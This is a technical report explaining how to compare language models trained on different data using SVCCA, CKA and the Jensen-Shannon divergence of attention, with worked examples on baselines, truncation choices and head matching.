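# Comparing models trained on different data with SVCCA and the Jensen-Shannon divergence of attention

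## What is compared when two trained models are compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data, so two networks of the same design will differ if they are trained on different data. To find out what the data changed, one can compare the networks' answers, or run both networks on the same text and measure how closely the numbers they compute along the way agree. Two measures for this second comparison are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares the activity of whole layers, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions and so suits the attention patterns of language models.

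Suppose a team trains one language model on news and another, of the same design, on fiction, then runs both on the same thousand sentences and finds that their internal numbers differ. The training data may have caused the difference, but training also involves random choices, so even two models trained on the same news articles would differ internally. The gap between the news model and the fiction model contains both effects, and comparing a single pair of models can't separate them.

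Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, that two models with similar outputs may still have quite dissimilar internal representations. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifying layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Layers, neurons and attention heads

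A network processes its input in a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every neuron produces one activation per token.

An activation matrix is the table of these numbers, with one row per token and one column per neuron. Here is an invented one, for a layer of three neurons and a text of four tokens:

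| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| river | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| froze | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| overnight | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Each row is the layer's representation of one token. Each column contains one neuron's responses across the whole text, and the comparison uses no other information about that neuron.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, adds a component called an attention head. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, then passes on a weighted sum of information from those tokens. The weights are never negative and they sum to one, so they form a distribution, the attention distribution for that head at that position. For one head at the word "overnight" it might be:

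| The | river | froze | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Half the attention weight is on "froze". The head has one such row for every position, and a model has many heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examines the heads of BERT-base, a Google language model, one by one. BERT-base has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

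*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure of that name, mostly to study how image networks learn. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has been used on attention since at least 2019. That year, Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, used it to compare attention distributions in recurrent networks, an older design, and Clark and colleagues used it to compare attention heads within BERT.

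### Why neuron 1 in one model is not neuron 1 in the other

Training starts from random weights and takes the training examples in random order. A seed is the number from which the computer generates these random choices, and a run is one complete training of a model with its own seed. A new seed can also slightly change the examples themselves. In the *PolyPythias* project, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models under new seeds with software that shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so each run trained on different sequences from the same corpus.

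Subtracting one run's activation matrix from another's, column by column, can make two networks look different even when they compute the same thing. Suppose a neuron in the layer after the invented one above multiplies the three activations by 2, 1 and −1. For "river" it computes 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 2.2. If we swap neurons 1 and 3, along with their incoming weights, the activations for "river" become 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2. If we also reorder the next layer's weights to match, to −1, 1 and 2, the sum is still 2.2. The same holds for every token and every later neuron, so the rearranged network gives the same output as the original on any text. Yet neuron 1 of the original and neuron 1 of the copy have a correlation of about 0.01 over the four tokens, so they would look unrelated if we matched neurons by number.

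*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) puts the general fact in one line of algebra: a layer's output is a sum over its neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and count the arrangements. A plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 of them, all computing the same function, and only the seed determines which one a run arrives at. (The argument concerns runs with separate random starts. Two models that continue training from one shared checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, at least begin with the same ordering.)

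Transformers have more of this freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the weight changes that leave a transformer's function intact. Attention heads can be reordered because the layer adds up their outputs, and so can the neurons of the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. One can also rotate the entire residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result, provided that all the weights reading from it or writing to it rotate too (and that the model's normalization steps are first rewritten in an exactly equivalent form). Each coordinate then becomes a mixture of the original ones, so the rotated copy may have no single neuron that corresponds to neuron 1, and reordering neurons would not be enough to match the two models. A comparison of layers therefore has to allow for weighted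 sums of neurons, as SVCCA does.

A neuron's number therefore carries no information across runs, but whether two runs learn the same thing in a different arrangement is an empirical question. In an early toy example, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same curve-fitting task from different random weights. Plots of each network's most active neurons looked nothing alike, but the best-matching weighted sums of neurons were almost identical up to a change of sign. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) found a milder effect in real language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Models with different designs had rather similar representations, but their individual neurons differed.

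Attention is easier to compare in one respect, because the columns of an attention distribution are tokens, and the second token is "river" in both models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) chose to compare attention across seeds for this reason in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. But the heads are still numbered arbitrarily, so Bali and colleagues first pair each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other run. Without this step, called head matching, a different ordering of the heads would look like a difference in attention.

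### The same text for both models

Both models must run on the same fixed inputs, called the probe set, so that each row of one model's matrix describes the same token in the same context as the corresponding row of the other's. Otherwise the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the texts, and the differences between the texts can easily be larger.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, measured how much an added instruction changes a model's attention. They used Meta's LLaMA models and also Alpaca and Vicuna, two families that other developers made by training LLaMA further. They ran each model on plain sentences, then again with a short instruction in front, such as a request to translate the sentence into German, and compared the attention only within the original sentence. Adding the instruction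 changed a single model's attention by more than the difference between two closely related versions of Vicuna given identical text.

Any score also depends on the probe set used to compute it. A news model and a fiction model might agree closely on weather reports but poorly on dialogue. *Lost but not erased*, a 2026 paper on speech models that switch from one language to another partway through training, compares them on 500 held-out samples of the first language because it is looking for traces of that language. This choice suits its question, and using samples of the second language would have addressed a different one. When the question is general, repeating the comparison on a second probe set is an easy check. Wu and colleagues did this, and their results held.

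Even on the same text, two models' activation matrices may not have matching rows, because models often have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) gives the example of "pineapples", which is one token in the linguists' annotation of a sentence but two tokens, "pinea" and "pples", for a language model. When two models differ in this way, one activation matrix has an extra row, and the attention distributions have different lengths.

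Researchers usually convert token-level values to word-level values. For activations, Wu and colleagues keep only the row for each word's last token. For attention, they follow Clark and colleagues in adding up the attention *to* a word's tokens and averaging the attention *from* them. If a head gives 0.3 to "pinea" and 0.2 to "pples", the word receives 0.5. Each row still sums to one. *ABLE* (2026), which compares models by how much each token contributes to an answer, spreads a token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the character scores in each word. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a stricter control. It repeats its analysis using only words that form a single token in every model, with consistent results.

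These repairs make the tables the same shape, but they cannot undo the tokenizer's effect on the computation. A model that receives "pinea" and "pples" has to combine them into a word before it can do anything else with it. Developers also commonly build a tokenizer from the training text, so if the news model and the fiction model each had their own, the data would affect the models through the tokenizer as well as through training. An experiment on data is simpler if both models use the same tokenizer, chosen before training starts.

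### Two questions and two baselines

Suppose the news model and the fiction model get an SVCCA score of 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement. Whether that is high or low depends on which of two possible baselines we compare it with.

The chance baseline is the score a measure gives to two unrelated representations. One can estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one activation matrix, so that "river" in one model lines up with "overnight" in the other, and recomputing the score. The baseline is often well above zero because a layer with many neurons has many possible weighted sums, and some of them will agree by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width or depth alone can raise similarity scores, and uses such shuffling to correct for this. A score above the chance baseline means that the two layers are related.

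Similarity above chance is weak evidence about the effect of training data, because any two competent models of English will have something in common, whatever English text they were trained on. Showing that the data made a difference requires a seed baseline, which is the measured distance between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Suppose a model trained on news articles and one trained on fiction have a similarity of 0.60, and shuffling gives a chance baseline of 0.30. If two models trained on the same news articles also have a similarity of 0.60, the measure has detected no effect from the fiction. If they have a similarity of 0.85, their distance is 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the news and fiction models, and the difference in data is a plausible explanation for the remaining 0.25. The chance baseline is 0.30 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish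 between them.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the training data. Comparing two models is a comparison of artifacts, but whether the data caused a difference between them is a question about procedures. Answering it requires several runs for each data condition, meaning each body of training data under comparison. Sellam and colleagues released 25 runs of BERT that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their data, and van der Wal and colleagues provide ten runs at each of five model sizes. Such collections provide a seed baseline for one data condition, but they don't include runs for the second.

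Some recent studies include the comparison in their design. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trains ten runs for each of three training objectives and correlates the representations of all 45 pairs of runs within each objective. It also relates the models to human brain activity and compares the similarity of the resulting maps within an objective with their similarity between objectives. The news-and-fiction question calls for the same design, with data conditions in place of objectives. *Lost but not erased* uses two reference points. Pairs of models trained only on the second language from different initial weights show the most agreement one can expect, and a model with no exposure to the first language shows how much agreement arises without it.

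Researchers comparing released models often have to use whatever reference they can find. Gao and colleagues argue that a divergence between attention patterns counts as high or low only relative to a reference value. They take theirs from two versions of Vicuna that have the same size and training data but differ slightly in text formatting and in how the training loss is calculated. They are right to use a reference, but this one is probably too low. Both versions start from the same LLaMA model, so the value leaves out the variation that separate random initializations would add, and a divergence above it might still fall within the range of two ordinary runs on the same data.

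## How SVCCA scores two layers, and what it ignores

SVCCA compares two activation matrices whose rows describe the same tokens and produces a single score between 0 and 1. It finds weighted sums of one layer's neurons that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. Because the weights can take any value, the arbitrary numbering of neurons doesn't affect the score. For the same reason, the score misses some differences that training data might cause. It also depends on a few computational choices that vary between papers and aren't always reported.

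### From two activation matrices to one score

The procedure that Raghu and colleagues introduced has five steps.

1. **Centre the columns.** Subtract each neuron's mean activation from its column. Call the results X and Y, each with n rows.
2. **Take the singular value decomposition.** This rewrites X as a product, X = U S Vᵀ. Each column of U is a pattern across the n tokens, built as a weighted sum of neurons. The patterns have length 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. S contains one singular value per pattern, in descending order. A squared singular value, divided by the sum of all the squares, is the share of the layer's variance in that direction.
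3. **Truncate.** Keep the largest directions until they explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
4. **Find the canonical correlations.** Choose a weighted sum of the directions kept from X and another of those kept from Y so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller set runs out.
5. **Average the correlations.** The result is the SVCCA score, and one minus it is the SVCCA distance.

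Raghu and colleagues truncate because they regard most low-variance directions as noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also gives a numerical reason: canonical correlations are sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix's largest singular value is much larger than its smallest.

Step 4 sounds like a search, but it reduces to one matrix product. Let U now contain only the k directions kept from X, let W contain the l directions kept from Y, and let m be the smaller of k and l. Take weights a and b whose squares each sum to one. The patterns Ua and Wb then also have length 1, so their correlation is aᵀ(UᵀW)b. The highest value this can reach is the largest singular value of M = UᵀW, and the later canonical correlations are the remaining singular values in order. The two usual summaries, in the form given by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues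 (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, are therefore norms of M:

- mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m = (nuclear norm of M) / m
- mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²) / m = (Frobenius norm of M)² / m

An SVCCA score is normally a nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Squaring reduces the contribution of weak correlations. For example, ten correlations of 0.3 add 3 to the nuclear norm but only 0.9 to the squared Frobenius norm.

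Neither formula contains S, so the size of a direction has no effect once the direction is kept after truncation. A direction with 50% of a layer's variance and one with 1% each contribute one correlation to the average.

### A worked example

Here are three invented layers, A, B and C, with two neurons each, run on the same four inputs. Each column already has a mean of zero.

| Input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
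|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −0.2 | −4.2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 |

Within each layer the two neurons are uncorrelated, so they are the singular directions. In each layer, the squares in the first column sum to 36 and those in the second sum to 4. The first neuron therefore accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%, so the 99% rule keeps both.

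A1 and B1 are identical, A2 and B2 have a correlation of 0.6, and the cross terms are zero. M is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.6, and the score for A and B is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. Between A and C, the small neurons are identical instead, and the large ones have a correlation of 0.6. The score is again 0.8, and the mean squared correlation is 0.68 in both cases.

So B and C get the same score, even though B matches A exactly on 90% of its variance and C on only 10%. In real layers the neurons overlap and M is not diagonal, but the score is calculated the same way.

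### Should a measure ignore linear changes?

The example reflects a property that Raghu and colleagues wanted, called invariance to invertible linear transformation. Suppose we replace a layer's activations X with XT, where T is any invertible matrix. Every new neuron is a weighted sum of the old ones, and we can recover the old ones from the new. The same weighted sums are therefore available, so the canonical correlations don't change.

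The argument for this invariance is that the next layer can undo the change. If that layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix R, then replacing R with T⁻¹R gives (XT)(T⁻¹R) = XR, and the network computes what it did before. The next layer's constants can likewise cancel a constant added to each neuron. On this view, a measure that distinguishes X from XT detects a difference that need not affect the network's output. Klabunde and colleagues arrange such transformations in a hierarchy. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotating a layer, and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear change, so a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes also ignores the other two.

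Kornblith and colleagues point out that, because of truncation, the invariance holds only if the retained subspace stays the same. Suppose we divide A2 by ten and multiply the weights applied to it by ten. The network still computes the same function, but A2 now accounts for about 0.1% of the layer's variance, so step 3 drops it and leaves only A1. The score against B rises from 0.8 to 1, and the score against C falls to 0.6.

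Kornblith and colleagues object to the invariance itself because, they argue, training depends on scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. If training stops early, or the model has more weights than the data can determine, the solution depends on the input's scale. Two layers related by an arbitrary T are therefore equivalent in a finished network but not during training. Kornblith and colleagues also found that scale is consistent between runs. They trained two image networks of the same design from different random weights, and the two directions in which an intermediate layer's activations varied most arranged the test images in much the same way in both. Distances between inputs depend mainly on such directions, and are useful for tasks such as judging whether two images look alike. Kornblith and colleagues argue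 that a measure should ignore only rotations and a uniform rescaling of the whole layer.

They also found a pattern in transformers that canonical correlations miss because of the invariance. Transformers alternate attention sublayers with feed-forward sublayers, and each sublayer in their models included a step that rescales every neuron separately. CKA, the similarity score they propose instead, showed a regular difference between the two kinds of sublayer after this step, and the difference was consistent across networks. Canonical correlations are identical before and after the step, so they could not show it.

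Raghu and colleagues are right about what a following linear layer can compute, but their premise holds for only some parts of a transformer. The layers that read the residual stream first normalize it, partly by dividing by the size of the whole vector. A rotation preserves that size, but an arbitrary invertible linear map may not, which is why Li and Shen's list of function-preserving changes to the residual stream includes only rotations and not all invertible maps. SVCCA applied to the residual stream therefore ignores some changes that would alter the model's output.

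The more serious problem for comparing training data is that the data could easily affect scale. For example, the news model and the fiction model might both have a direction that tracks whether a sentence is inside quotation marks, but it might account for 2% of the variance in one model and 30% in the other. If the direction has the same pattern across tokens in both models, its canonical correlation is 1 despite the difference in variance. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which distinctions a layer makes, but finding out how prominent the data made each one requires another measure.

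### As many directions as inputs

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that any measure with this invariance fails on a small probe set. In their Theorem 1, X and Y are activation matrices with n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons). Both have rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a measure s doesn't change under invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

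To prove this, we extend X, which has n independent rows of length p, to a square invertible matrix X′ by adding p − n rows, chosen so that all p rows are independent. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way. Then T = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and X′T = Y′. The first n rows of that equation give XT = Y, so every such Y is a linear change of X. A measure that is unaffected by linear changes must give X and Y the same score, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

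For canonical correlations, the shared value is 1. With n inputs, the centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and two layers that both fill that space have exactly the same weighted sums. The centred columns of the first activation matrix in this report, with three neurons and four tokens, fill all three available dimensions. Without truncation, this matrix would have a mean canonical correlation of 1 with any other three-neuron layer that also fills them.

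A milder version of the problem occurs when truncation leaves k directions in one layer and l in the other, and k + l is greater than n − 1. The two subspaces must then share at least k + l − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension produces a correlation of exactly 1. With 500 inputs and 400 directions kept in each layer, at least 301 of the 400 correlations equal 1, so the score cannot fall below 0.75. In the worked example, with two directions per layer and four inputs, one of the two correlations had to be 1.

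This is easy to avoid with language models because every token supplies a row. Kornblith and colleagues had 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences in their transformer comparison. The risk returns if a study keeps only one row per sentence, such as the last token's activations or the average over all tokens. A thousand sentences would then give only a thousand rows for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Even with more rows than neurons, unrelated layers score above zero by chance, and the tests with known answers measure this effect.

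### Choices that change the reported score

Two papers that report SVCCA may have calculated it differently. The original paper itself gives two rules for how many directions to keep. In the main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, which is a sum of squared singular values. The formula in their appendix instead keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the unsquared total. This second rule can keep more directions, because squaring reduces the small singular values' share of the total. For the three-neuron matrix mentioned above, the singular values are about 1.33, 0.92 and 0.04. The first two account for 99.95% of the variance but only 98.4% of the sum of singular values, so the first rule keeps two directions and the second keeps all three.

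Papers also average the correlations differently. The formula printed in the 2017 paper divides their sum by the size of the smaller layer, while many later papers divide by the number of directions kept. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity*, combine the threshold on singular values with division by the number kept. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) describes the standard definition as using a 99% variance threshold and the same division.

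The worked example shows how much this matters. Here are the scores for layer A, with A2 divided by ten, under each combination:

| Keep 99% of | Divide by | Score with B | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared singular values | directions kept (1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| squared singular values | layer width (2) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| singular values | either (both are 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Dividing by width means that a layer can score less than 1 with itself. For example, a layer of 100 neurons that keeps 20 directions has 20 correlations of 1, so it scores 0.2. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) uses a layer's SVCCA with itself to estimate how many dimensions the layer occupies. Most of the correlations in that study were close to 1 or 0, so the score between two layers roughly counted their shared dimensions. That count is reasonable to want,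 but it is a poor measure of the distance between models. If training on fiction only reduced the number of directions a layer keeps, the score would fall even if the remaining directions matched perfectly.

Dividing by the number of directions kept has the opposite weakness, illustrated by a thought experiment from Raghu and colleagues. One layer has 50 dimensions, and two others have 200 each. In both of the larger layers, 50 dimensions match the first layer; the other 150 are noise in the second layer and useful but different in the third. Plain canonical correlation gives the same result when the first layer is compared with either of the others. Raghu and colleagues present truncation as the remedy, since it would cut the second layer to about 50 directions (if the noise is small) and leave the third at 200. The number of directions kept then separates the two cases, but both scores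 are still 1 because the average runs over the smaller layer's 50 directions. A model that has learned everything another model has learned, and much more, can therefore get a perfect score. For this reason, a study that reports SVCCA should also report how many directions it kept in each model.

The variance rule fails worst when a single direction holds nearly all of a layer's variance, perhaps because one neuron has enormous activations. If that direction holds 99.2% of the variance in a layer of 768 neurons, the rule keeps it and drops the other 767. The average is then a single correlation, between the outlier direction and the weighted sum of the other model's neurons that fits it best. If the remaining variance is spread evenly, the rule based on unsquared singular values would keep 758 directions of the same layer. If the outlier's share were 99.1% in one run and 98.9% in the next,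 the variance rule would average over one direction in the first run and many in the second. Someone comparing data conditions could easily mistake such a jump for an effect of the data.

Some researchers avoid thresholds by fixing the number of directions. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) takes the top K directions in both models and averages over K. Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, fix K at 10 to compare language models with image models. A fixed K makes the average comparable across layers, although ten directions may contain most of one layer's variance and little of another's. It also leaves out any detail in the directions with less variance. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, correct image captions scored clearly higher than unrelated ones, but captions with one wrong detail, such as a swapped object or attribute, scored almost as high as the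 correct ones. The same happened with the other three measures they tried, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

Other variants combine the correlations differently. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* defines canonical correlation similarity as the sum of squared correlations, with no division. *Looking Inside LLMs* replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, which stretches the scale near 1. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.99 becomes 2.65, so near-perfect correlations dominate the total. According to Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, the official SVCCA code by default removes only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, then applies a threshold of 0.98 when it averages the correlations. Because of these differences, scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The choice matters less within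 one study, provided that the seed baseline and the comparison between data conditions use the same variant.

### Weighting the correlations

One fix is to give important directions more weight in the average. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) developed one such method in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, after studying how layers change during training. They compared each layer at many points in training with its final state, in image networks and in recurrent language models. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training and picked out the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. The most correlated directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others kept drifting.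 Morcos and colleagues concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, which a plain mean weights as heavily as the stable directions.

Their measure, projection-weighted CCA, weights each canonical correlation by how much of the layer it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical pattern in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the activations of that layer's neuron j. Then:

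- raw weight of pattern i = |hᵢ · x₁| + |hᵢ · x₂| + …, summed over all neurons
- score = the average of the ρᵢ, weighted by these raw weights

In the original worked example, layer A's raw weights are 6 for the large direction and 2 for the small one, which normalize to 0.75 and 0.25. The score with B is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the score with C is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.7, so the measure now separates the two cases. If we divide A2 by ten, the scores change to 0.99 and 0.61, without the sudden jump that a threshold would cause when a direction crosses it.

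Morcos and colleagues tested projection weighting on synthetic layers that combined a shared signal with unshared noise. As the number of noise dimensions grew relative to the signal, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure, while the projection-weighted mean stayed largely stable. SVCCA fell between the two, so truncation also partly corrects for the noise. In a deep recurrent language model, projection weighting showed the layers nearest the input settling first, but Morcos and colleagues report that this pattern changed noticeably with the unweighted mean.

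Projection weighting has two drawbacks. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. With A2 divided by ten, the score between A and B is 0.99 with A's weights but 0.90 with B's. According to Miranda and colleagues, the published code seems to take the weights from the layer that loses fewer directions to truncation. The weights also add up absolute values over individual neurons, so rotating a layer can change them. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list projection-weighted CCA as invariant only to uniform rescaling. This is a problem for transformers, because their residual stream can be rotated without changing the output.

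Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring removes the second problem. If we square both the products in the weights and the correlations, the result is exactly the share of variance in the first layer that a linear regression on the second can explain. For layer A, this share is 0.94 with B and 0.42 with C. It does not depend on rotation, but it is still asymmetric.

CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, weights both layers at once. Its linear form is

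CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm and X and Y have centred columns. The numerator has two equivalent readings. It adds up the squared products between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. It also compares two tables of similarities between *inputs*, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry, so CKA is high when the two layers place the same inputs near each other.

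CKA closely resembles the mean squared canonical correlation when written in terms of singular directions. Both add up the squared overlaps between each direction of X and each direction of Y, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two directions. In the worked example, where SVCCA scored both pairs at 0.8, the variances are in a ratio of 9 to 1. CKA is therefore (81 × 1 + 1 × 0.36) / (81 + 1) = 0.99 between A and B, and (81 × 0.36 + 1 × 1) / 82 = 0.37 between A and C.

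With such heavy weighting, a few large directions can determine the result. For example, if two 768-neuron layers share only an outlier direction with 99.2% of the variance, their CKA is above 0.999. Kornblith and colleagues show that penalizing large weights in the canonical correlation step gives measures between the two extremes. Suitably normalized, the result equals the mean squared canonical correlation when the penalty is zero and approaches CKA as the penalty grows. They advise against this for exploratory work, partly because the meaning of "similar" then depends on the penalty. Using SVCCA and CKA side by side is simpler. If CKA is high and SVCCA is low, the models probably share their largest directions and differ in the many small ones.

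### A perfect score with unrelated training signals

All these measures use only activations, and Sweeney proves that this leaves out something that matters for further training. Sweeney considers two classification tasks that share one network up to its final layer but have no labels in common, such as dog breeds and types of truck. On the same inputs, the activations entering the final layer are identical for both tasks, so the SVCCA score is 1.

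Training adjusts the final layer's weights according to a gradient, and each example's gradient is the product of its activation vector and its error vector, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. When Sweeney places both tasks in one shared list of labels, errors on the first task involve only dog breeds and errors on the second only trucks. The inner product of two gradients, one from each task, equals the inner product of their activations times the inner product of their errors. The errors have no labels in common, so their inner product is always zero, and every update for one task is at right angles to every update for the other. In a numerical check with 500 inputs, 128 neurons and between 5 and 100 classes per task, SVCCA was 1.000 each time, while the alignment of the gradients was 0.000. CKA also fails to detect this difference between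 the gradients.

The SVCCA score is correct here, because the activations are identical by construction. But the proof shows that two models with similar activations need not respond similarly to further training. Sweeney found the same in an experiment with language models that kept the prompts fixed and changed only the word the model had to produce as a label. The activations stayed the same, but how much training on one task helped with another varied. Choosing a source task by activation similarity found the best one 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors found it 66.7% of the time.

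In less contrived cases, similar activations often accompany similar training signals. Across 30 pairs of tasks in small networks, Sweeney found a correlation of 0.90 between CKA and gradient alignment over the whole network.

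## How Jensen-Shannon divergence compares attention, and what it ignores

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two attention distributions over the same tokens. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.693 if they have no token in common. Unlike SVCCA, it involves no search for matching directions. But it ignores how much information a head takes from each token, which can be almost none even when the token's attention weight is large. Anyone using it must also decide how to pair the heads of the two models.

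### From two distributions to one number

The measure builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution P with a second distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Each term is P's weight on one token multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' weights on that token. A token with zero weight in P adds nothing. The sum is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

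The Kullback-Leibler divergence is awkward for comparing models for two reasons. First, it depends on the order of the distributions. For the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. Second, it has no upper limit. If P gives some weight to a token and Q gives it almost none, the ratio of P to Q becomes very large, and if Q gives it zero, the ratio is infinite. Attention weights never reach zero in theory, but a computer may round them to zero.

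The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, use this form to compare attention:

- R = (P + Q) / 2
- JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

Swapping P and Q leaves R unchanged and only exchanges the two terms, so the measure is symmetric. It is finite because R contains half of P. The ratio p/r therefore never exceeds 2, and its logarithm never exceeds ln 2. KL(P‖R) is a weighted average of such logarithms, so it can't exceed ln 2 either, and the same goes for Q. The maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, occurs only when no token receives weight from both. With logarithms to base 2 the maximum is 1 bit, so a published value means little without its unit. (The square root of the divergence also behaves like an ordinary distance, which is useful in statistical tests.)

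Take the attention distribution at "overnight" from the start of this report, and suppose that the corresponding head in a second model has the weights on "river" and "froze" the other way round:

| | The | river | froze | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.15 |

"The" and "overnight" add nothing because their ratios P/R and Q/R are 1. The other two tokens give KL(P‖R) = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.375) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.375) = 0.042. KL(Q‖R) is the same, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.042 nats, or 0.061 bits.

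If we choose one of the two models with a fair coin and draw a token at random according to its attention weights, the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is the average amount of information the token gives about which model we chose. If the two models never attend to the same token, the token always identifies the model, and the divergence is one bit. The divergence does not depend on the tokens' positions. Moving a given weight to the next word or to another paragraph gives the same divergence, provided that the resulting sets of weights are the same.

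A model produces one such row for every head and position, so a study needs an average. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, compute it separately for each layer:

D = (1/N) Σ over inputs (1/H) Σ over heads (1/W) Σ over positions JS(P, Q)

Here N is the number of inputs, H is the number of heads in the layer, and W is the number of tokens in the input. The formula averages within each input first, so one token in a ten-token sentence has ten times the influence of one token in a hundred-token sentence.

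Papers don't always use "Jensen-Shannon divergence" for the same quantity. Gao and colleagues give a formula that leaves out the average distribution R. It takes half the sum of KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), which is symmetric but has no upper limit, and adds the results over the words of a sentence without dividing by the number of words. For the weights (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), this gives 6.9 for a single word, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.685. If their code follows the formula, their values grow with sentence length, but comparisons with their own reference value are still consistent.

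### When most of the attention goes to the first token

Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "river", while another gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to "froze". The first token adds nothing to the divergence because both heads give it the same weight. For each of the other two tokens, the head that attends to it gives it twice the average of the two heads' weights, so the divergence is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. If we delete the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, the first head puts all its weight on "river" and the second puts all its weight on "froze". The divergence rises to 0.693, the maximum.

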